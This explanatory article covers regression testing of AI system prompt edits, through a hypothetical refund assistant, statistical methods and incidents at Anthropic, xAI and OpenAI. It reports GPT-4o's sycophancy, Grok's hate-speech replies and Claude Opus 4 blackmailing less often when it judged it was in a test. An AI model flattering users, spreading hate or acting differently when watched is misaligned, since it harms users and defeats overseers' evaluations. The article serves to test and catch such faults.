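The first suite missed the loss because none of its evaluations were sensitive to it. Anthropic doesn't say what the evaluation that revealed the loss measures, how many cases it has or whether the 3% is in percentage points. One plausible explanation for the loss is that the model uses the text between tool calls to work things out. Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so a suite of mostly easy problems could miss the effect of a word limit. Staff might have noticed the problem in daily use, but some were running test builds rather than the version customers had. The limit also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic had written it for Opus 4.7.

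Anthropic promised to run a broad test suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continue the ablations, restrict model-specific lines to the model they are for, and release risky changes more slowly. In July, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team described the new routine to the software developer Simon Willison. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that a designated owner must approve every change to the system prompt. The team starts with tests of whether the agent completes coding tasks correctly, then adds tests for habits that users complain about, such as the agent telling them to go to sleep. When asked, Wu said these tests did not give the team complete confidence in a prompt edit.

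That month, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The word limit had also caused no measurable loss in weeks of testing. The later suite is presumably better, but it can't rule out losses that it doesn't measure.

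There is also a dispute about whether Anthropic removed the limit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user confirmed that "verbosity instructions" were still in the prompt after April 20. But the phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", don't come from the 25- and 100-word limits. An unofficial copy of the prompt from April 5, on the software documentation site Mintlify, already contains "short and concise", so the user had probably found an older line that Anthropic never said it would remove. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) points out that parts of the prompt are visible while Claude Code runs, so users who save copies can check such claims.

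### Edits that help one task and hurt another

Generic advice can do far more damage than Anthropic's word limit did, at least in small models. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested four additions to a minimal prompt on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B: a short reminder to follow instructions, a set of generic rules placed after the user's request, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance written to avoid conflicting with the task. Each model was tested on three tasks of 30 cases each: extracting data as JSON, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following format instructions. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check.

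| Model and task | Minimal prompt | Reminder | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, format | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, format | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

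The generic rules cut Qwen's score on document questions from 26 to 9, a drop too large to blame on chance, and raised its extraction score from 4 to 22. Its total over all 90 cases fell only from 50 to 48, so a deployer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the rules did almost nothing. The full system prompt raised the total to 65, and the same deployer would have released that edit even though it broke ten document answers.

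Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. The minimal prompt scored badly on extraction because the models wrapped the JSON in other text, and almost any firm instruction about format would have helped. Llama's drop from 19 to 16 on document questions could be chance. The models are small and old, each case ran once, and Commey wrote both the prompts and the tests. The document checks tested for citation marks and expected words, not whether the cited source supported the answer.

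### What the suite should contain

A *regression suite* is a fixed set of test cases that a deployer reruns after every change. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, which is few enough to run each time, and more for products where mistakes have serious consequences. Coverage matters at least as much as size. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) plans separate tests for each of six kinds of risk, including factual errors, advice outside the product's scope and instability after updates.

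A suite needs cases for the fault that prompted the edit. The shop's developer has replayed the kettle conversation hundreds of times, but that shows only how the assistant handles one customer with one excuse. The suite should include customers who were traveling, who received the item as a gift, or who are one day late.

Most of the suite should consist of ordinary conversations that the product already handles well. The deployer should draw them at random from its logs, because people who invent test cases tend to think of problems they already know about. These cases can catch damage where nobody expected it.

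The suite also needs requests that are allowed but resemble forbidden ones. For example, a shop customer who was in the hospital might ask for a refund 29 days after delivery. These cases detect over-refusal and test the exceptions to a rule. Wu told Willison that the Claude Code prompt contained instructions that were right about 90% of the time. One was to always verify changes to a user interface, which made little sense when the user wanted a quick text correction.

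Conflict cases, such as the shop's customer who claims that a manager has approved her refund, test which instruction the model follows. Logs are also a good source of these cases. When Anthropic read transcripts of its own staff's work, it found single requests in which the agent received instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and not to add comments.

Past incidents belong in the suite permanently, because a later edit can bring an old fault back. After an incident, the Claude Code team adds the code change that caused it to the test set for its automated code reviewer. User complaints can similarly supply test cases for a prompt.

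Finally, someone other than the prompt's author should write paraphrases of some cases and keep them hidden from the author. Otherwise the author can tune the prompt to the exact wording of the tests. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian et al., 2026) measured this effect on agent skills, not system prompts. These skills are reusable packages of instructions and code that an agent revises as it gains experience. When the tests demanded the exact same output as before, revised skills passed 97.2% of the tests they had already faced but only 71.0% of hidden ones. When the tests checked for the right behavior instead, they passed 96.1% and 90.3%.

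It's safer not to rewrite tests while fixing a failed edit. Yi and colleagues also found that when the system generated new tests for each attempted repair, 24% of the repaired skills it accepted had regressed, compared with 9% when the tests were frozen.

A frozen test can still be wrong. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately recorded faulty outputs as correct, and the tests blocked 31% of genuine fixes. The share fell to 8% when the system could retire a test that contradicted a known correct answer. A deployer should correct a bad test, record the reason, and rerun both versions of the prompt on the corrected test.

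### Grading the answers

Scripts should grade anything code can check, such as whether the assistant called the refund tool, whether a date matches the order record, or whether an answer exceeds a word limit. They cost little to run, give the same output the same grade every time, and make clear what they measured.

For questions of meaning, such as whether a sentence amounts to a promise, deployers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers against a written standard. Drawing on earlier studies, Commey gives a rough cost of $10 to $50 per thousand answers, compared with over $1,000 for human graders, and a correlation with human grades of 0.70 to 0.85. The standard should contain narrow questions. "Does the answer state or imply that the customer will receive a refund?" is easier to grade consistently than "Is this a good answer?"

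Before relying on a judge, the deployer should compare it with people:

1. Two people who know the policy independently label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs plenty of failures, even if failures are rare in practice.
2. They discuss the answers they disagree on. If they disagree often, the written standard is unclear, and the judge can't be expected to do better.
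3. The developer adjusts the judge's instructions on half of the sample and measures its errors on the other half.
4. The deployer repeats the comparison whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions.

A judge's overall rate of agreement with human labels can be misleading. Suppose that 20 of 200 labeled answers contain a false promise. A judge that never flags one would miss all 20 and still agree with the human labels 90% of the time. The deployer should therefore count missed promises and false alarms separately.

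Even a small false-alarm rate matters when failures are rare. Suppose the judge finds 18 of the 20 promises and wrongly flags 4 of the other 180 answers. If the new prompt's true failure rate is 2%, then 400 answers contain about 8 false promises. The judge would flag about 7 of them and about 9 harmless answers, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. A person should read the 16 flagged answers, which takes only a few minutes.

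Yi and colleagues provide some evidence on how the two methods compare. The error rate was 2.5% for tests that a program could decide and 7% for tests that needed a majority of five votes from a judge. Their system did worst when the same model performed the tasks and wrote the tests, probably because it had the same blind spots in both roles. A shop whose assistant runs on one provider's model may get better tests by using another provider's model to write and grade them.

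### Why the total isn't enough

Qwen's totals show how a gain on one task can hide a loss on another. Treating every newly failed case as a fault doesn't work either, because language models vary from run to run and almost any change breaks a few answers.

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) compared five models from OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 family. The models labeled online comments and discussions as toxic or not, using four prompts, and the researchers treated each pair of models as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% still broke at least one answer that had been right. In 63.8% of the regressions, a model had given the same answer in 20 runs, so these weren't all borderline cases.

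Ma and colleagues recommend reporting results by slice, a group of related cases, and raising an alert only when a slice's score changes by more than a set amount. In their dataset of GitHub discussions, 42.5% were toxic, but these accounted for 90% of the regressions. The updates had therefore mostly harmed the detection of toxic discussions, which was the product's purpose. The models are long out of date, but the reason for using slices still holds.

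*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) tested two changes that developers had made to the prompts of mini-SWE-agent, an agent that fixes software bugs. The study ran the old and new versions on 500 bugs with the model Devstral Small 2.

| Edit | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions for submitting finished work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
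| Ordinary tool calls instead of a strict text format | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The second edit was a great success overall, but the agent did worse in a fifth of the slices. That fraction probably overstates the damage, because some slices held as few as five bugs and one additional failure was enough for a slice to count as worse. Muse and colleagues had also built the slices so that the old version fixed nearly all or nearly none of the bugs in each. Where it had fixed them all, random variation could only lower the score.

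CASPER is a method for test suites that are too expensive to run in full. It uses the old version's logs and results to group the cases into slices, then runs one to four cases from each slice on the new version. It ranks the slices by how likely they are to have regressed, based on how the agent's behavior changed. For the two prompt edits, the ranking did 27% to 49% better than a random order on a measure of how early the damaged slices appear. That could save a lot of time when each case takes an agent an hour. A shop's cases are short chats, so it can run all of them and sort them by topic without an algorithm.

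### How often a suite gives the wrong verdict

A test suite can reject a harmless edit or pass a harmful one. Yi and colleagues measured both errors for Self-Regression-Test, which writes eight tests per skill from the agent's past successes and failures, then accepts, repairs or rejects each update. In an audit of 600 updates, half of them harmful, the method rejected 8% of the harmless updates and let through 11% of the harmful ones.

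These rates may not carry over to system prompts, because a skill usually does one job while a system prompt affects every conversation. The 600 updates were also artificial. On 150 updates that agents had actually proposed, the system's F1 score, which accounts for both kinds of error, fell from 0.90 to 0.85. For updates involving irreversible actions it was only 0.61, which is a concern for deployers whose assistants can pay out money.

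Still, the rates help a deployer interpret a failed test run. Suppose a deployer's suite is as accurate as this one and one edit in ten is harmful. Out of 100 edits, the suite would stop about 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 7 of the 90 harmless ones. Over 40% of the edits it stopped would be harmless, so someone should read the failing answers before abandoning an edit.

Tests also help the people who review edits. Yi and colleagues asked 18 graduate students in software engineering to judge updates. Seeing the tests raised their accuracy from 54.8% to 84.6% and cut the median review time from 95 seconds to 61.

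### Removing one line at a time

Ablation helps a developer find which line of a prompt is responsible for a change in results, which comparing the old and new prompts may not reveal. The developer makes a version of the prompt for each line, with only that line removed, and runs the suite on every version and on the full prompt. If results on a slice of the suite improve without a line, that line is probably harmful. If nothing changes, the line may be unnecessary.

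The instruction may also have a duplicate. The invented shop's new prompt twice tells the assistant to offer a member of staff, in the refund rule and in the older line 5 about problems it can't solve. Suppose the developer removes line 5 and the assistant still makes the offer to customers who are outside the policy. The developer then restores line 5, removes the offer from the refund rule and gets the same result. Each instruction looks unnecessary, but if the developer deletes both, the offers stop. Line 5 also covers customers with broken goods, and the developer would see its effect on them only if the suite included such customers.

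Some lines may do harm only in combination with others. Anthropic says that its word limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so a test that added only the limit to the old prompt might have found nothing. Lin and Liu found with their job-scoring agent that editing one part of a prompt can affect judgments governed by another. The developer should therefore run the suite on the exact prompt that will go to customers, even after testing each edit separately.

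Testing every combination of lines is impractical for a long prompt. Each line can be present or absent, so a prompt with n lines has 2ⁿ versions, which is 64 for the shop's six lines and over a million for twenty. A reasonable compromise is to remove each line on its own, then remove as a group any lines that deal with the same behavior. With twenty lines and 920 cases, the single removals alone require 18,400 conversations, so a deployer might run them only occasionally and test the full prompt after every edit.

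### The refund assistant's suite

The hypothetical shop already has 800 conversations that staff have graded for quality reviews, including the 200 about refunds that the manager read. The developer sorts all 800 by topic and adds 120 new cases.

| Slice | Cases | What the assistant must do | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Previously graded** | **800** | | |
| Orders and delivery | 260 | Give the status and date in the order record | Script |
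| Product questions | 180 | Agree with the help page | LLM judge |
| Refunds within the policy | 150 | File a request and say that staff will decide | Script for the request, LLM judge for the wording |
| Damaged or wrong items | 100 | Offer to bring in a member of staff | LLM judge |
| Refunds outside the policy | 50 | State the rule, promise nothing, offer a member of staff | LLM judge |
| Everything else | 60 | Answer correctly and politely | LLM judge, with a sample read by staff |
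| **New** | **120** | | |
| Late returns with different excuses | 30 | State the rule, promise nothing, offer a member of staff | LLM judge |
| Allowed requests that resemble late returns | 30 | File a request and say that staff will decide | Script and LLM judge |
| Conflict cases | 9 | Behave as set out for each case | Script and LLM judge |
| Questions about the prompt and the return rules | 2 | Admit to having instructions; explain the rules | LLM judge |
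| Past incidents | 9 | Avoid the original mistake | Script or LLM judge |
| Held-back paraphrases | 40 | Same as for the case they reword | Same as for the case they reword |

The developer needs to correct some of the old grades before using them. Staff used to mark an answer as right if it told a customer within the policy that she would get a full refund. Under the new rule, the assistant should say that it has filed a request and that staff will decide. If the shop kept the old grades for those 150 cases, the new prompt would appear to fail when it did what the manager wanted. In 9 of the 50 conversations outside the policy, the assistant made a false promise. The developer can use those 9 to check whether the edit fixes the fault and the other 41 to check whether it breaks something.

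Each case must also store the tool results and the date of the original conversation. Otherwise a customer who was 29 days past delivery when the developer wrote the test would be outside the policy two days later, and the correct answer would change.

A member of the support team who doesn't edit the prompt writes the 40 paraphrases, half from the late returns and half from the allowed requests. The developer sees only how many of each kind pass. If the developer needs to read a failed paraphrase to understand the failure, that paraphrase moves to the visible part of the suite and the support team writes a replacement. The team also adds recent conversations every few months, because customers will start asking about products and problems that weren't in the original 800.

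## Telling a real regression from chance

The shop's developer runs the 800 previously graded cases through the old prompt and then the new one, and grades both sets of answers afresh. (The shop and all its results in this section are invented.) For refunds within the policy, an answer passes if the assistant files the request. It doesn't also have to say that staff will decide, because the old prompt never told it to. The old prompt passes 640 cases (80%) and the new one 616 (77%). Either the edit made the answers worse, or the difference is due to chance and the old prompt could also have passed only 616 on another run.

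### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favors the likely tokens. Once two runs differ by a single token, the rest of their answers can diverge, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

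At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so every run of the same prompt should give the same answer. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

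The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A provider's server processes customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

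With routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test. Serving software has begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but a deployer that rents a closed model can't install them. Fixing the random seed isn't enough either, because the seed controls the random choice of tokens but not the rounding in the model's calculations (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

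Lowering the temperature just for the tests is a bad idea because it changes the behavior they are meant to measure, as Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic. A case that the assistant passes 60% of the time at its normal setting might pass every time at temperature 0, while customers would still get the wrong answer 40% of the time.

### Separating the noise from the edit

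The developer can measure the noise by running the old prompt twice. Suppose 50 of the 800 cases change result between the two runs, 26 from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. All 50 changes are due to chance, because nobody edited anything between the runs.

With the new prompt, 48 cases that passed under the old one fail, and 24 that failed now pass. Many of these 72 cases would probably have changed even if the old prompt had been run again, but chance doesn't easily explain why twice as many got worse as got better.

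To find out whether a particular case broke, the developer can run it ten more times with each prompt. If it passes ten times with the old prompt and once with the new one, the edit almost certainly broke it. If it passes six times with the old prompt and five with the new one, it was always a borderline case. The original two results shouldn't count towards these totals, because they are the reason the developer chose the case.

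### Two ways to compare the same results

The obvious way to compare the prompts is to treat the two totals as if they came from separate sets of cases. A pass rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases has a standard error, its typical chance deviation, of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is 1.41 percentage points for the old prompt and 1.49 for the new one. The standard error of the difference is √(1.41² + 1.49²), or 2.05 points, so the 3-point fall is about 1.5 standard errors. If the edit had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time, so the fall is not significant at the usual 5% level.

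But both prompts answered the same 800 cases, and this calculation ignores that. McNemar's test uses it by comparing the results case by case:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt passes** | 592 | 48 |
| **Old prompt fails** | 24 | 136 |

The 728 cases with the same result under both prompts don't help to decide which prompt is better, so the test sets them aside. If the edit made no difference overall, each of the other 72 would be as likely to break as to get fixed, like 72 tosses of a coin. The expected number of breaks would be 36, with a standard deviation of √72/2, or 4.24. The actual number, 48, is 2.83 standard deviations higher. Squaring that gives the usual form of the test:

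> (48 − 24)² / (48 + 24) = 576 / 72 = 8

If the edit has no overall effect, a result of 8 or more has a probability (*p*) of about 0.005. A common correction for small numbers subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 7.3 and a *p* of about 0.007, so the fall is significant with or without the correction.

Pairing helps because cases differ in difficulty. With either prompt, the model finds a question about a delivery date easier than a rambling complaint about three orders. The first calculation counts this variation as uncertainty about the edit's effect, while the paired one cancels most of it. The estimated fall is still 3 points, but its 95% interval is now 1 to 5 points instead of −1 to 7.

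### How many cases a comparison needs

A deployer should decide before testing how small a loss it wants to be able to detect. Suppose it wants to detect a fall from 80% to 77% with 80% power, meaning that the test would find a real fall of that size four times out of five, at the 5% significance level. A simplified version of Miller's formula gives the number of cases:

> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / 0.03²

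The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.03 is the size of the fall. *V* is the variance of the difference on one case. For unpaired totals it is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.337. For paired results it is the share of cases whose result changes, minus the square of the fall.

| Design | *V* | Cases | Conversations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.337 | about 2,900 per version | 5,900 |
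| Paired, 16% of cases change result | 0.159 | about 1,400 | 2,800 |
| Paired, 9% change result | 0.089 | about 780 | 1,600 |
| As above, with five runs of each case per version | 0.039 | about 340 | 3,400 |

So the shop's 800 cases are just enough for a paired comparison. An unpaired comparison would detect a real 3-point fall only about 30% of the time.

The 16% row uses a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), a Meta paper based on comparisons of many pairs of models. Two prompts on one model will often agree more than two different models do. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalyzed 40 comparisons between open-weight models and found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. In the shop's case the factor is nearly 4. Kotawala also warns that with some sample-size calculators built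 for unpaired tests, adjusting the output for pairing in the obvious way gives half the number of questions needed.

### Repeated runs are not extra cases

The last row of the table applies only if the developer averages the five results for each case before comparing the prompts. McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail for each case, so the developer would use the standard error of the 340 differences instead. Treating the repeats as 1,700 separate cases would be a mistake, because all five answers in a case respond to the same customer. The 200 replays of the kettle conversation also count as one case.

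*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this mistake by running 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. Pooling a model's 495 runs would give an interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so the repeats added little. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for the median model by only 14%.

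Wang found much larger gains from repetition. On a programming test with 164 questions, pairing alone made differences of 8 points detectable, and pairing with averaging made differences of 2 to 4 points detectable. The results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues looked at the score of one model, where most of the uncertainty comes from which problems are in the test. Pairing removes much of that uncertainty, so more of what remains is random variation between runs, which averaging reduces. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature, which leaves less random variation to average away.

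Repeating tests also can't make a narrow set of cases representative. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov's summary. A shop cares mostly about the second, and needs conversations from more customers to measure it well.

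Related cases cause a milder form of the same problem. Miller found that treating questions about the same passage as a group tripled the standard error on one reading test. The shop should therefore group each of its 40 paraphrases with the case it rewords.

### False alarms across slices

A significant fall in the total doesn't show which slices got worse, so the developer compares the results for each one. When fewer than about 25 cases have changed, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly than to use the formula. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) applies the same cutoff.

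| Slice | Cases | Broke | Fixed | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and delivery | 260 | 9 | 7 | 0.80 |
| Product questions | 180 | 6 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Refunds within the policy | 150 | 22 | 2 | 0.00004 |
| Damaged or wrong items | 100 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Refunds outside the policy | 50 | 1 | 8 | 0.04 |
| Everything else | 60 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |

The more slices the developer tests, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With six tests, it is 26%.

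The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With six slices, *p* must be below 0.0083, and only the slice of refunds within the policy meets that threshold. The correction makes real regressions harder to detect, and Kotawala calculates that with 40 comparisons it roughly doubles the number of cases needed. So the developer should still read the seven broken answers about damaged items, which takes minutes.

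The developer can reasonably judge the improvement on refunds outside the policy by the ordinary 5% standard, because those refunds are the reason for the edit and the developer decided before seeing any results to test them. That standard would not be reasonable if someone had picked out the slice afterwards because its results looked good.

Refunds within the policy account for 20 of the net loss of 24 cases. Twenty-two of these refund cases broke, and in most of them the assistant told the customer that staff would decide but never filed the request. The pass rate for refunds within the policy fell by 13 points, which is hard to see from the 3-point fall in the overall rate. The edit isn't ready for release, even though it reduces false promises.

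Each time the developer revises the prompt and tests again, a harmful version has another chance to pass by luck. A test with 80% power to detect a 3-point fall will miss a real fall of that size one time in five. If the developer tried five versions that each caused such a fall, and the results were independent, at least one would pass 67% of the time. Testing the final version on fresh cases reduces this risk.

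### When no failures turn up

Some failures are too rare to detect by comparing pass rates. Suppose a prompt produces no false promises in 300 independent trials. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The deployer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of trials with no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

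In 100,000 relevant conversations, a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false promises. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the 300 trials can't show that. To bring the limit down to 10 in 100,000, the deployer would need about 30,000 clean trials.

The shop has only 80 cases of refunds outside the policy, counting the 30 new late returns. If a revised prompt passed all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 3.7%, or about 15 false promises a month among the shop's 400 such customers, which the shop could still afford to honor.

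### Errors by the judge

All these calculations assume that the grades are right. An LLM judge makes mistakes, and its verdict on the same answer can also vary between runs at temperature 0, as *MARO* (2026) notes from earlier work. If the deployer has measured the judge's errors, it can correct the failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for accuracy, which becomes this for failures:

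> true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The judge in the example of 200 labeled answers has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. If it flags 16 of 400 new answers, or 4%, the corrected rate of false promises is about 2%. But the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 4 errors in 180 answers and could plausibly be 4%. In that case, the judge would flag about 16 answers even if none contained a false promise.

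More test cases don't make a judge more accurate. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges grade 141 answers in a safety test. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost.

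When one judge grades the answers from both prompts, some of its bias cancels out. A judge that is too strict about tone, for example, will usually be too strict with both. But an edit can also lead to answers that the judge misreads. The shop's new prompt makes the assistant say "staff will decide on your refund", and a judge might take that for a promise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two versions are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can make the worse one look better. The developer should have people label answers from both prompts and compare the judge's error rate on each set.

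### What a passing suite cannot show

An edit can be harmful even if the test finds no significant change. *Judging the Judges* (2026) says that nonsignificant results on its 400 cases should be read as a lack of evidence at that sample size. The confidence interval is more useful than the significance verdict because it shows how large a loss is still plausible. An interval from a 1-point gain to a 7-point loss doesn't rule out serious harm, but one from a 1-point gain to a 1-point loss is much more reassuring.

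Even a narrow interval applies only to conversations like those in the suite. In a pilot experiment by Dong and colleagues, changing a length limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make a small model fail many cases it had passed. Customers will vary their requests far more than that. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment to NIST from researchers at Princeton, points to a growing number of reports that AI agents do worse in real use than on benchmarks.

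The statistics also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as with customers. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it concluded that it was in a test. If a model recognizes a suite as a test, adding cases only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested. Replaying real conversations reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so the deployer should also compare the suite's failure rate with the rate in live conversations of the same kind. A large gap would show that the suite's pass rate is a poor guide to what customers get, although the cause may be that customers asked harder questions, not that the model recognized the test.

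## Releasing an edit, watching it and undoing it

The developer adds the line "File the request with the refund tool before you answer" to stop the invented shop's assistant from losing valid refund requests, then tests the new version on fresh cases. The assistant now files requests as reliably as it did with the old prompt and makes few false promises.

It would be safer for the shop to give the new prompt to a small share of customers first than to give it to all of them that afternoon. In this *staged release*, the shop is also ready to return to the previous version, called a *rollback*, if something goes wrong.

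### The release, step by step

1. A second person reads the edit and the answers that it changed in the tests. If the author has misunderstood the refund policy, the author's test cases probably contain the same mistake.
2. The software accepts a new prompt only from a few named people, and only after the review. This stops edits that nobody tested at all. The limit has to cover every route by which text reaches the model, including the code that assembles the prompt.
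3. A small, random share of customers gets the new prompt while the rest keep the old one. These customers will ask things that nobody put in the suite. Running both prompts at once also keeps a holiday sale or a courier strike from distorting the comparison.
4. The deployer waits before widening the release. Some harm takes time to appear, such as a complaint from a customer who has heard nothing from staff for a week.
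5. During the wait, someone watches a few signals chosen beforehand. They should include the original fault, its opposite (for the shop, refusing valid requests), complaints and transfers to staff.
6. Before the release, the deployer writes down which results will trigger a rollback and who may order it at night or on a weekend. People who have worked on an edit for weeks can easily find reasons to give it another day.

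A routine release should normally apply only to new conversations. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that changing an earlier developer message mid-conversation makes its API drop the model's stored reasoning, which can lower answer quality. After a serious fault, the rollback should also apply to open conversations, even though their answers may get worse for this reason.

### Two failures at xAI

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement the next day, reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 to the prompt of the version that answers posts on X. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and it bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes.

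The problem lasted a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI did not publish the wording of the edit, name the person responsible or explain how the edit got past review. Grok's posts blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's account of who edited its prompt isn't evidence. In February, xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

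xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok posted praise for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code that feeds into Grok brought deprecated instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and was live for 16 hours. xAI used ablation to find the lines responsible and named three: a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and a line that began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

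According to xAI, the second and third lines made Grok put being engaging ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech. Both lines look harmless, so a reviewer might well approve them, and a test that used only polite posts would not have revealed the problem.

The ablation was worth doing. On July 9, xAI had deleted the line about well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims, but it later blamed three other lines.

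xAI kept its May promises only in part. It did publish prompts, and outsiders could follow its edits in July. The promised review may have worked exactly as designed and still missed the fault, because the instructions arrived with a code update and not as an edit to the prompt. xAI's explanation doesn't mention whether anyone reviewed that update or tested the prompt it produced.

The monitoring wasn't fast enough. The sixteen hours that began at 11 p.m. ended at 3 p.m. the next day, and xAI says it observed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8", so at least three hours passed between the discovery and the shutdown. In its first public response, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), the company said it was removing posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. With a rollback condition such as "any reply that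 praises Hitler", the staff on duty could have acted on the first such reply.

### A prompt edit as an emergency measure

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company's evaluations had looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

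None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec has a section against it, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). The user trial couldn't replace such a test, because people often like being flattered. A shop that judged its assistant by customer ratings would have the same problem, since a customer who has just been falsely promised a refund will probably rate the assistant highly.

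The rollout started on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night and on Monday began returning to the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares copies of the two prompts that a well-known hacker had extracted. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user’s vibe". The new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, initially blamed the old prompt for the model's sycophancy. OpenAI later said that the "vibe" line wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

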